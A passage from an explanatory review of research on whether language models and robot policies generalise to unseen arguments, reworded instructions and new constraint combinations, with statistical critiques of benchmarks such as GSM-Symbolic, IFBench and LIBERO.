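Critics soon questioned how much the results showed. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it notable that scores varied so much between sets of 100 questions with the same templates. For a small model called Phi-3.5-mini, the worst and best sets were around 15 percentage points apart. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that chance alone would produce this much variation. Phi-3.5-mini answered 82.1% of the new questions correctly. If it had that chance of success on every question, the standard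 deviation for a set of 100 would be √(0.821 × 0.179 / 100), or 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 17 points apart, which is no smaller than the observed spread.

The new questions could also involve harder arithmetic. In the template for the toy problem, the number of balls ranges from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, so the template cannot reproduce the original question, which has 14 balls and 62 toys. The critics measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in additions of different lengths, and estimated that it would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points across the benchmark. The estimate comes from one template, and the same calculation for Llama-3-8B gave a difference of only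 0.8 points, but it shows how larger numbers could lower accuracy without any failure of reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They chose ranges close to those in GSM8K and reported that the numbers did not become significantly larger. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this and found that the numbers were in fact systematically larger. They then retested 20 of the open models with a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others. In simplified form it is

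log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (new version) + c × (size of numbers)

where a is a separate baseline for each template, and "new version" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original. To measure size, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. The original toy problem scores log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1. A version with 60 blocks, 50 animals, 40 rings and 300 toys scores about 7.6. If b remains clearly below zero when c is in the equation, the new versions are harder for some reason besides the size of their numbers.

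Without the term for number size, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change, and adding it removed the significance in four of them. When the models wrote short programs for the calculations, the effect of number size disappeared. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learnt from the training data, the explanation closest to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed.

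This weakens the original claim without refuting it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily be statistically insignificant, so the other 12 models may have had small drops as well. All 20 models were also fairly small and came from 2024 or earlier.

The effect is slight on a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 of the generated questions and their originals, without finetuning it on the templates. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the generated questions. The model got 18 questions wrong after getting the original right, and five right after getting the original wrong. The 1,000 questions come from only 100 templates, about ten per original, so a few awkward templates could account for the whole difference. Still, a drop of 1.3 points makes it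 unlikely that this model merely remembers answers to the original questions.

Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 75.7% of the GSM-Symbolic questions right, and 85.5% of a version with an extra clause meant to make them harder. Opus scored 20 points below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and did better on the questions meant to be harder, which suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring. These figures are therefore poor evidence for or against generalisation to new arguments.

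In a separate GSM-Symbolic test, adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The extra clause changes the template, so this result is not evidence about unseen arguments. A rerun in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) also casts doubt on it. After an audit removed clauses that a sensible reader might take into account, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The audit left only 117 of 945 questions, and Apple never released the original questions, so the rerun is not an exact replication.

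### Separating a harder argument from an unseen one

Unseen arguments are often longer, rarer or larger than seen ones, so a model might do badly on them even if it had trained on them. The dispute over GSM-Symbolic is one example of this general problem, which may also have affected CoPoet's scores.

Difficulty can affect accuracy even when novelty stays the same. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched maths templates for the names and numbers that would give a model the most trouble. Their program changed one slot at a time and kept the versions for which the model's internal activations were least like those recorded when it answered correctly. On these versions, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B fell by 9.0% from its level on the original problems, compared with 2.2% on an equal number of random versions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. The researchers had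 not trained the models on either sample, so there is no obvious reason to think that one was newer to the models than the other.

The search looks for failures, so its figures do not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter one. They show that an average over random arguments can hide very bad cases. Mondorf and colleagues also finetuned a model on such problems, but they tested it on whole templates held out of training. Holding out some values from each training template would have tested new arguments directly.

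Ni's arithmetic benchmark divides its problems into "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" by the length of the numbers. A drop in performance on the out-of-domain problems is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company that trained the model knows what was in the training data.

| Model | In-domain lengths | Out-of-domain lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
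| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

These labels describe the benchmark's ranges, and the models may well have trained on longer numbers. Longer numbers also require more steps, each with its own chance of error. The two Gemini rows support this second explanation. The same model lost 29 points with little reasoning, but just over 1 point when it could reason at length, using about 21 times as many tokens per problem. If it had been unable to apply arithmetic to unfamiliar lengths at all, the extra reasoning would probably not have closed the gap. The extra reasoning also lowered its score on the shorter numbers by 6 points.

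Where researchers can train the models themselves, a better control is to train two copies on different sets of arguments and test both copies on both sets. Suppose that one copy trains on common words and the other on rare names, with the same templates, and that they get these hypothetical scores:

| | Tested on common words | Tested on rare names |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on common words | 90% | 60% |
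| Trained on rare names | 80% | 70% |

Each column compares the same test items when seen and unseen, so the difference within a column is the effect of novelty. Accuracy is 10 points lower on unseen arguments in both columns. The differences within rows also depend on how hard the names are. In the top row, accuracy is 30 points lower on unseen arguments, and 20 of those points come from the rare names being harder, matching the 20-point gap between the two scores on seen arguments (90% and 70%). In the bottom row, the unseen arguments are the easier names, so the model scores higher on them than on the arguments it has seen.

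Pyatkin and colleagues tested all their models on the same values, so their experiment fills only one column of such a table. They would have to test the models on the larger numbers too to fill the other. "Exactly 30 sentences" would be a better instruction for this than "at most 30 sentences", which almost any short response satisfies. No single response length could satisfy a whole range of exact numbers.

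## A familiar task in new wording

A paraphrased template presents a familiar task in new wording, whereas the experiments on unseen arguments kept the wording and changed the argument. Such paraphrases must be very common in practice, because users do not know how a developer phrased the training instructions.

### When a rewording changes the task

By a strict test, two templates ask for the same task if the same responses are correct under both, whatever the argument. "Write a sentence on the subject of 'love'" is therefore a paraphrase of "Write a sentence about 'love'", but "Write a sentence that contains the word 'love'" is not. Real cases are often harder to judge.

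Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, finetuned models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. One training instruction is to "decide whether the passage answers the query". A more detailed one adds that the passage must answer the query directly and substantially, and that a passage that merely touches on the topic is irrelevant. Suppose the query is "how long do cats live" and a passage about feeding old cats mentions in half a sentence that many reach 15. The passage answers the query, so it is relevant under the short instruction but probably not under the detailed one.

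The added criterion changes the task by the strict test, but it may have changed very little in the experiment. Choi trained on the same passages with the same labels under both instructions, so the criterion never altered a training answer. The evaluation also scored how the model ranked passages, and a stricter standard could lower every passage's score without changing the order. The ten instructions Choi used for testing were meant to add no such requirements.

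Replacing 'plate' with 'dish' raises a different difficulty. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, studied robots that follow instructions such as "put carrot on plate". If the plate is the only dish on the table, "put carrot on dish" asks for the same thing. If there is a bowl next to it, the new instruction is ambiguous, and a robot that uses the bowl has arguably done nothing wrong. In "Write a sentence ending in 'plate'", the same replacement always changes the task, because the instruction is about the word itself. (One could also treat 'plate' as an argument, which would make 'dish' an unseen argument in a familiar template. Watts and Cui treat the whole instruction as wording, since the robot has to do the same thing either way.)

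They checked the phrases for ambiguity by hand. For one of their two robot models, they discarded eight of 23 apparent wording effects because the less successful phrase could have referred to more than one object.

Many experimenters use language models to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, one model rewrote 285 prompts and two others judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints. After this check, 262 rewrites remained. A model's approval may not be enough, though. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 240 machine-approved paraphrases of robot instructions, and one author who reread them judged that 78 changed the task. That judgement came from a single reader who knew the hypotheses, and leaving out the doubtful paraphrases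 did not change the results much. Still, if a third of the paraphrases in a test change the task, some of the measured failures may be reasonable responses to a different request.

### New wordings for research tasks in 2023

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write instructions for standard research tasks. They collected 319 instructions and compared how well finetuned models did with these unseen wordings and with templates from the models' finetuning data.

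The five models came from three families. Flan-T5 is T5 finetuned on an enlarged version of the FLAN data, Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA finetuned on about 52,000 instructions, and T0++ is the model that CoPoet calls T0pp. The tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and 14 tasks from BIG-Bench Lite, a mixed collection.

| Model | Seen wording | Unseen wording | Drop (points) |
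|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The paper's text reports larger drops than its results table. The text puts the average drop at over five points, but the five drops in the table average 3.8. For the largest Flan-T5, the text gives a drop of 6.9 points and the table gives 2.2. The paper does not explain the difference.

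A few datasets account for much of the decline. The overall score is a plain average of four groups of tasks, one of which contains only two datasets. On one of those two, Vitamin C, the smaller Alpaca fell from 51.4% to 18.1%. Without that dataset its overall drop would be about 1.3 points instead of 5.6, and the larger Alpaca's would be about 0.9. T0++ fell from 99.6% to 60.9% on Winowhy, and without that dataset its overall drop would be about half a point. So new wording usually lowered these models' scores only slightly, but occasionally by a lot. The effect also varied between wordings of the same task. When asked to pick the right description of a piece of code, the larger Flan-T5 averaged 72.9% on the unseen wordings, with a standard deviation of 22.2 points between them, compared with 1.7 on the seen wordings.

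It is also doubtful whether the students' instructions were strict paraphrases. The seen templates were general enough to go with almost any question, such as a request to pick the correct option. For BIG-Bench Lite, the students wrote separate instructions for each task, and the sample they were shown for one task asked for an English description of some Python code. For MMLU, they wrote general instructions that were much closer to the seen ones, and the effect was smallest there. The drop was under one point for four of the models and 2.2 points for the fifth, and T0++ did slightly better with the new wordings.

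Sun and colleagues put most emphasis on their finding that, on seven BIG-Bench tasks, the larger Flan-T5 did slightly better with wrong instructions from its finetuning data than with right instructions it had not seen in finetuning.

| Instruction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seen, from the most similar training task | 60.5% |
| Seen, but for an unsuitable task | 57.4% |
| Unseen and suitable, by the students | 56.8% |
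| Unseen and suitable, by the task's designer | 56.4% |
| Nonsense | 39.3% |
| Seen, but negated | 30.0% |

The wrong instructions lead by about one point or less. They beat the students' instructions on four of the seven tasks and the designers' on three, so the ranking could easily have come out the other way. We still need to explain why the wrong instructions did so little harm.

The reason may be that the unsuitable instructions were wrong only about the subject. One task was to identify the part of speech of a word in a headline. The unsuitable instructions presented it as a question about physics or the mood of a tweet, but like the suitable ones, they called for a choice from a list. The options were in the prompt, and the researchers took the option the model scored highest as its answer. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) offers some support for this explanation.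 Finetuning on a single example per task raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 27% to 97%, and the share of exactly right answers from 13% to 43%. With 200 examples per task, the share of exactly right answers rose only to 52%. Much of what the models gained from instructions may therefore have been knowledge of the format.

The instructions had at least some effect on Flan-T5's answers. When they were negated, so that the task was to give an answer that was *not* correct, accuracy halved. Had the instructions had no effect, accuracy would have stayed at about 60%, as it more or less did on two of the seven tasks.

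### Finetuning on one instruction

Sun and colleagues did not test the same models before finetuning, so their results do not show whether finetuning made the models worse at handling new wordings, perhaps by tying them to the wordings used in training.

Choi made that comparison in August 2026 with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each training run used 10,000 pairs of a query and a passage, always with the same instruction. Choi then tested the model with ten other instructions for the same task, before and after finetuning. For each instruction, the model reranked 100 candidate passages per query by

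score = log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant)

where P is the probability the model gives to each label. The quality of the ranking was measured by nDCG@10, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. *Instruction sensitivity* is the standard deviation of this number across the ten test instructions, so a model that ranks equally well under all of them has a sensitivity of zero.

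| Model size | Before finetuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Finetuning on one wording reduced the two smaller models' sensitivity to unseen wordings by 54% to 71%. It also made them better at the task. Before finetuning, the smallest model scored 0.20 with the worst of the ten instructions and 0.48 with the best. After finetuning with the short instruction, its worst score was slightly higher than its previous best. Higher average quality does not fully explain the lower sensitivity, because the finetuned 1.7-billion-parameter model scored lower on average than the 4-billion-parameter model did before finetuning (0.52 against 0.64) but was still less sensitive.

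This contradicts the simple claim that finetuning on a fixed wording makes a model brittle, but it is compatible with the drops that Sun and colleagues measured. Suppose a model scores 40% on every wording before finetuning, and afterwards scores 70% on the training wording and 60% on the others. Its score on the unseen wordings is now 10 points below its score on the training wording, but 20 points higher than before finetuning. Choi does not report the models' results on the training instruction itself, so the experiment provides no estimate of the drop between training and unseen wordings. It measures how much results vary among unseen wordings, and that variation shrank.

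The 8-billion-parameter model complicates the picture. Its sensitivity fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one, but the 95% confidence interval for each change includes zero: −0.0151 to +0.0032 for the first and −0.0073 to +0.0166 for the second. The difference between the two *is* statistically reliable, which sounds odd but follows from how Choi calculated it. If S₀ is the sensitivity before finetuning and S₁ and S₂ are the sensitivities after training on the short and detailed instructions, then

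(S₂ − S₀) − (S₁ − S₀) = S₂ − S₁ = 0.0189 − 0.0086 = 0.0103

The uncertain starting value cancels out of this difference. The interval for the difference runs from 0.0021 to 0.0173, and its sign was the same in all three training runs. So the choice of training instruction affected this model's sensitivity, though it is unclear whether either choice made the model more or less sensitive than it was before training.

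Training on the detailed instruction made the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to wording, but its rankings improved overall. It did better than before on eight of the ten test wordings, and its average rose from 0.71 to 0.73. Results were slightly worse with the shortest instruction printed in the paper, which only asks whether the passage answers the query.

A third training instruction, which also added a criterion for relevance, produced almost the same contrast with the short one. That could mean that extra criteria tie a model more closely to its training instruction. But the instructions with criteria were also longer, and the short one shares the phrase about whether "the passage answers the query" with at least one of the test wordings. Choi does not claim to know which property was responsible. Among other models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B leaned the same way without a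 reliable difference, and Mistral-7B showed no such pattern. (On a second dataset, whether sensitivity appeared to rise at all depended on the scoring method.)

### Single-word changes to robot instructions

Researchers have found much larger wording effects in robots. A *vision-language-action model*, or robot policy, takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. Developers make these policies by finetuning models already trained on images and text, so one might expect the policies to know that a hot plate is a kind of stove.

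Watts and Cui tested two finetuned policies, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing 'plate' with 'dish' lowered π0's success rate by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. π0 succeeded in 69% of attempts when told that the "purple eggplant goes on the sponge", and in 8% without the word 'purple'. In another task, however, adding 'purple' lowered success by 30 points. Even writing 'pepsi' instead of 'Pepsi' raised success by 44 points. π0 had been finetuned on several phrasings of each task to prevent this sensitivity to wording.

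These examples are extreme because Watts and Cui looked for large differences. A language model proposed pairs of phrases that differed by one edit, and the researchers kept the pairs with a statistically significant difference. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about 21 of the 426 pairs they tried for π0.5 would have passed by chance. But chance would not produce a difference of 98 points, or the contrast between kinds of task. A significant difference of at least 18 points appeared in 44% of pairs from tasks in the finetuning data, but in only 5% of pairs from other tasks, which is about the rate expected from chance.

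To get a better idea of what ordinary users would experience, the researchers showed 37 acquaintances videos of 12 tasks and asked them to request each one in their own words. π0 succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with these requests and 36.1% with the benchmark's standard instructions, though the second figure is uncertain because each task had only one standard instruction. π0 did no better with the ordinary requests than with deliberately convoluted ones, where it succeeded 24.5% of the time.

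The same 12 tasks provide evidence about unfamiliar objects. In five of them, every noun in the standard instruction also occurred in π0's training instructions. The success rate was 21 points lower on the other seven, where at least one noun did not. Watts and Cui then searched for the best wording of each task by having a language model suggest 16 wordings in each of three rounds, taking account of the scores so far. With the best wording for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. They retested the best wordings, and the gain was the same on arrangements of objects not used in the search, so it did not come from picking lucky runs.

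Most of the apparent difficulty with unfamiliar objects therefore came from what the instruction called them. 'Pepsi' in lower case did 39 points better than 'soda', although the training data never mentioned Pepsi, so a policy may fail on one unseen argument and succeed on another that refers to the same can. However, the 3-point gap remained after dozens of phrases had been tried in simulation. It shows that π0 could do the tasks, but a user who asks once would still often see it fail.

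The results for π0.5 were different. On ten tasks from its finetuning data, it succeeded 97% of the time with the standard wording and 47% with convoluted wording. On 18 tasks it had not been trained on, it succeeded 52% of the time with the standard wording, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with convoluted ones, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Judged by the drop alone, π0.5 was more robust to rewording on the tasks it had not been trained on.

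### When ignoring the instruction looks like robustness

A policy that ignores the instruction performs just as well when the instruction is reworded. If the scene makes the task obvious, such a policy can also have a high success rate. A small drop in success under paraphrase is therefore ambiguous until researchers measure how much the policy's success depends on the instruction.

They can do this with a wrong or empty instruction. Let s be the success rate with the standard instruction, p the rate with a paraphrase and w the rate at which the policy still completes the original task when the instruction asks for something else. Then s − w is roughly the part of its success that depends on the instruction, and

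(s − p) / (s − w)

is the share of that part which the paraphrase destroys. Suppose that s is 90%, p is 86% and w is 85%. The paraphrase costs only 4 points, but only 5 points depended on the instruction, so it has destroyed 80% of what there was to lose.

Several groups have run such tests on LIBERO, the main simulated benchmark for these policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) found that rewriting the instructions lowered the success rates of ten policies by 14 to 50 points. The average drop was smaller than for most of the other changes tested, such as moving the camera. When the instruction was left blank, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies least affected by rewording, did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up groceries. When the goal was changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, because the policies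 tended to carry on with the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) reports nearly the same movements when an instruction was replaced with strings such as "xxx".

Whether a policy can succeed while ignoring its instructions depends on the tasks. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified π0 received the instruction "do something" for every task. It succeeded 96.2% of the time on the grocery tasks but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene could call for any of several actions. *LangForce* (2026) suggests that a policy learns to ignore instructions when the training images are usually enough to predict them, since it can then learn the tasks without using the words.

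Li and colleagues made both measurements, testing three policies on four sets of LIBERO tasks with paraphrases and with instructions that belonged to another task in the same scene. Paraphrases reduced success only where success depended heavily on the instruction. Nearly all of the original OpenVLA's success depended on it, and on one set a paraphrase cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only on LIBERO-Goal, where all of its success depended on the instruction, and the drop was 10.4 points. Its stability on the other sets is therefore little evidence that it understands language, but on LIBERO-Goal it did handle most of the rewording.

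Even that figure depends on the paraphrases. Li and colleagues point out that the same policy lost about 33 points in another test on LIBERO-Goal. Their own paraphrases kept every reference to an object recognisable, while the other test also varied the names of objects, which caused most of the drop. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two such tests gave conflicting results for policies whose success rates on the standard wording were within 1.6 points of each other.

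This suggests that the flat results on unfamiliar tasks arose at least partly because π0.5 ignored the instruction, which is how Watts and Cui interpret them. It can't have ignored the instruction completely, since the best phrases they found raised success on those tasks from 52% to 66%. They did not test π0.5 with wrong instructions, which would have shown how much of the remaining success came from the scene alone.

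### How far the robot results apply to text models

The size of the robot effects probably does not carry over to text models. The LIBERO version of OpenVLA was trained on ten instructions per set of tasks, with a single fixed wording for each, which Li and colleagues call an extreme case of finetuning on one template. Text models usually train on far more varied instructions. A robot also has to make a long series of correct movements, and one bad grasp can ruin the attempt. The text models in these experiments only had to choose a label or an option. All of the robot results here also come from simulation.

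The small number of wordings in training cannot be the whole explanation, because Choi's text models also trained on a single instruction and the smaller ones became less sensitive to wording. One difference is that the robots had several tasks to tell apart, at least some of the time, while Choi's models had only one task. All 10,000 of their finetuning examples used the same instruction, so the correct label depended only on the query and the passage.

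Text models can therefore ignore instructions too, and this may affect Choi's own result. A model that had learnt to judge relevance whenever it was given a query and a passage would produce similar rankings under all ten test instructions, so its sensitivity would be low. That would suit a company that only wants relevance judgements, but it would be a poor sign for a model that also has to follow other instructions about the same passages. Choi does not identify a mechanism but lists specialisation in the task as one possibility.

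Something similar may explain a result about models that judge whether a robot has done what it was told. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models trained specifically for this task changed their verdicts less than general-purpose models did when the instruction was paraphrased. The paper suggests that the general-purpose models may rely more on the text of the instruction, in which case the specialised models are more stable partly because they rely on it less.

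The risk that a model succeeds without understanding the new wording is greatest when the instruction comes with material that shows what the task is, such as a passage and a query, or a question with its options. "Write a sentence about 'love'" has no such material, but a model that writes about any word in quotation marks would still handle "Compose a line on the theme of 'love'" without having learnt anything about paraphrase.

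A wrong-instruction test would be easy to add to Choi's experiment. One could instruct the finetuned model to answer "Irrelevant" if the passage answers the query and "Relevant" if it does not. A model that follows the instruction should reverse its ranking, whereas one that has only learnt to recognise relevant passages would keep the same ranking.

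## New requirements and new combinations of instructions

When both the template and the argument are new, the task is often new too. The instruction may combine requirements that the model learnt separately, as in "Write a sentence about 'harbour' and ending in 'grey'", or include one that it never trained on, as in "Write a sentence about 'harbour' without using the letter e".

If a model fails to end its sentence about the harbour in 'grey', an experimenter can look for the cause by testing familiar arguments ("about 'love' and ending in 'fly'") or each requirement alone. If the model fails to avoid the letter e, familiar arguments will probably not help. The experimenter needs to know how well the model would do after training on that requirement, because some requirements are hard even with training.

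### New words and new structures

Before instruction tuning existed, researchers were already separating new words in familiar structures from new structures. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands that a network translates into actions. Suppose that training includes these pairs:

- walk → WALK
- walk twice → WALK WALK
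- jump → JUMP

Networks trained to turn commands into action sequences scored 99.8% when the commands were split randomly between training and test. They scored at most 1.2% when training included "jump" only on its own and the test combined it with other familiar words. For example, they had to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP after seeing "twice" only with other verbs. They scored about 90% in the same test with "turn left", probably because the action of turning left also occurred inside many other training responses. When training included only short action sequences and the test required longer ones, the best score was 20.8%.

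COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applies the distinction to the meaning of English sentences. Some test sentences put a known noun in a new role, for example as an object when training had it only as a subject. Others have a new structure, for example a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject when training had such phrases only as objects. Accuracy was 96–99% on sentences like those in training and 16–35% on the generalisation set, where it was almost zero for the new structures.

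Text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into SQL database queries, are a more practical case. "How many people live in Texas?" and "What is the population of Ohio?" need the same query with a different state in it. Splitting the data by question can put one of these in training and the other in the test set, while splitting by query keeps both in the same set. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) built a simple system that picks a query template from training and fills its slots. It competed with earlier neural systems on the question split, but it must fail every question in the query split because it cannot produce a template that was not in training.

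The SCAN and COGS networks had no pretraining, so their scores are weak evidence about current language models. The way of splitting the data is still useful, because a model can score well on a random split of instructions even if it is completely unable to handle new structures.

### When each requirement is familiar

Even a model with no particular difficulty combining requirements will meet two less often than one. Suppose a model satisfies a subject requirement 90% of the time and a last-word requirement 80% of the time. If the failures are independent, it satisfies both 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the figure is 80%, and if they never overlap, it is 90 + 80 − 100 = 70%. A score of 50% on the combined instruction would therefore show that adding one requirement made the model worse at the other. CoPoet's published results don't permit this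 comparison.

The benchmark *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem by scoring requirements separately. Models draft documents from an outline, with constraints attached to individual sections, such as writing one section in German. The score is a weighted share of the constraints satisfied, so adding constraints does not automatically lower it. On the same short outlines, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 with the fewest constraints to 0.93 with the most, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Constraints on other sections also lowered GPT-5 nano's score on a given section.

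Some of the denser tasks may contain contradictions, since the program that generated them did not check every constraint against the others. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.93, so the great majority of the constraints could be met together, and contradictions can explain only a small part of GPT-5 nano's fall. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these constraints the models trained on, but the result shows that combining requirements is much harder for some models than for others.

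### Building instructions in new structures and new words

Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen had more control over the training data in *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025). They finetuned seven open models to turn building instructions into Python code that places washers, screws, nuts and bridges on an 8 × 8 grid. A simulator ran the code and checked whether the board was right. Boards are called "regular" if they contain repeated arrangements and "simple" otherwise.

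All the finetuning instructions were synthetic, such as "Place a blue washer in the 2nd row, 2nd column." People had also written instructions for the same boards in their own words, such as "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge." For a more distant test, the researchers used TidyBot, a dataset about tidying household objects, which differs from the finetuning data in wording, objects and task. The results below are for models finetuned on both kinds of board.

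| Model | Simple boards, human wording (before → after) | Regular boards, human wording | TidyBot, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9% → 32% | 2% → 5% | 55% → 4% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 10% → 26% | 2% → 12% | 17% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7% → 59% | 0% → 25% | 55% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14% → 48% | 20% → 23% | 82% → 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 54% | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% → 48% | 0% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
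| Llama-3.3-70B | 11% → 78% | 7% → 15% | 0% → 20% |

Every model improved on human-written instructions for simple boards, though none had trained on human wording. Some of this improvement came from following the required answer format. Before finetuning, the two Qwen3 models broke that format on at least 95% of these instructions, so their starting scores of zero do not show that they misunderstood the task. Llama-3.3-70B and the two Qwen2.5-Coder models made no format errors before finetuning but still gained 34 to 67 points.

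On TidyBot, three models got worse after finetuning, including Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which fell to zero. Two stayed at zero, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.3-70B improved. The pattern was nearly the same for TidyBot's own "seen" objects, which were also absent from the finetuning data. Finetuning on a narrow set of instructions can therefore destroy the ability to do a related task, but it does not always do so. Both models that improved are large, though CodeLlama-34B got worse despite being larger than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

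In a separate experiment, Kranti and colleagues finetuned the models only on simple boards. The models then built 98% to 100% of new simple boards from synthetic instructions, but at most 35% of regular boards. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B built 88% of the regular boards before this finetuning and 5% after it. It still answered in the required format every time, so it must have lost some ability to produce the right arrangement. Because the wording was synthetic in both training and testing, this is a fairly direct test of new structures, though the prompts for regular boards also offered an extra function for placing whole objects.

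New wording by itself also caused a large drop in accuracy. Models finetuned only on regular boards built about 60% of them from synthetic instructions but only 10% to 23% from human ones. Some of the human instructions were probably unclear, since a person who tried to follow them rebuilt only 76% of the regular boards, compared with 98% of the simple ones. That person still did far better on the regular boards than any of the models.

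### IFEval and IFBench

IFBench tests models on requirements that were meant to be new to all of them. Pyatkin and colleagues took unreleased user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and added constraints from a list of 58, none of which are among IFEval's 25 constraint templates. One requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another allows only words whose length is a prime number. A person checked that each prompt and constraint made sense together. The benchmark has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each.

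Tülu 3 did far worse on IFBench than on IFEval at every stage of training, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised finetuning | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Final released version | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| DPO version with new RLVR training | 92.2% | 44.6% |

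The new RLVR training used IFEval's constraints and 29 others, a set called IFTrain. It started from the DPO version, so its gain on IFBench was 19.1 points, and not the 15.7 that a comparison with the released version would suggest. With 300 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is roughly 12 to 27 points. (The paper's introduction gives the final score as 45.9%, which the results tables list for a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.)

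A high IFEval score did not guarantee a high IFBench score. Another RLVR run from the same DPO version scored 89.7% on IFEval but only 30.6% on IFBench. A version of Llama 3.1 that was trained with RLVR directly from the pretrained model and prompted to reason before answering scored 88.2% on IFEval and 54.1% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's small set of constraints. The scores fit that conclusion, but, as with unseen arguments, a harder test would produce lower scores even without overfitting. They deliberately included challenging constraints. Many involve counting letters or syllables, which is hard for a model that processes text in larger pieces.

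Scores by category suggest that difficulty matters a good deal. The DPO version of Tülu 3 satisfied 45.3% of IFBench's counting constraints but 7.0% of those on the choice and arrangement of words. Novelty alone does not easily explain the gap, since all of these constraints were supposed to be new, although some may have been closer to the training data than others.

Researchers could separate the effects of difficulty and novelty by training one copy of a model on IFEval's constraints and another on IFBench's, then testing each copy on both sets. The same method applies to common words and rare names.

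### IFBench scores in 2026

In the 2025 paper, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, Grok 4.3 now ranks first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, published more of the company's results in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the company's index of general capability, but at least 17 points behind on IFBench.

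Models from the same developer tend to get similar scores, and a small Claude model does about as well as a large one. This suggests that the scores depend on how each company trains its models as well as on general ability. According to Ai2, an employee of the testing company thinks that most developers put more effort into coding and tool use, which do little for this kind of instruction following.

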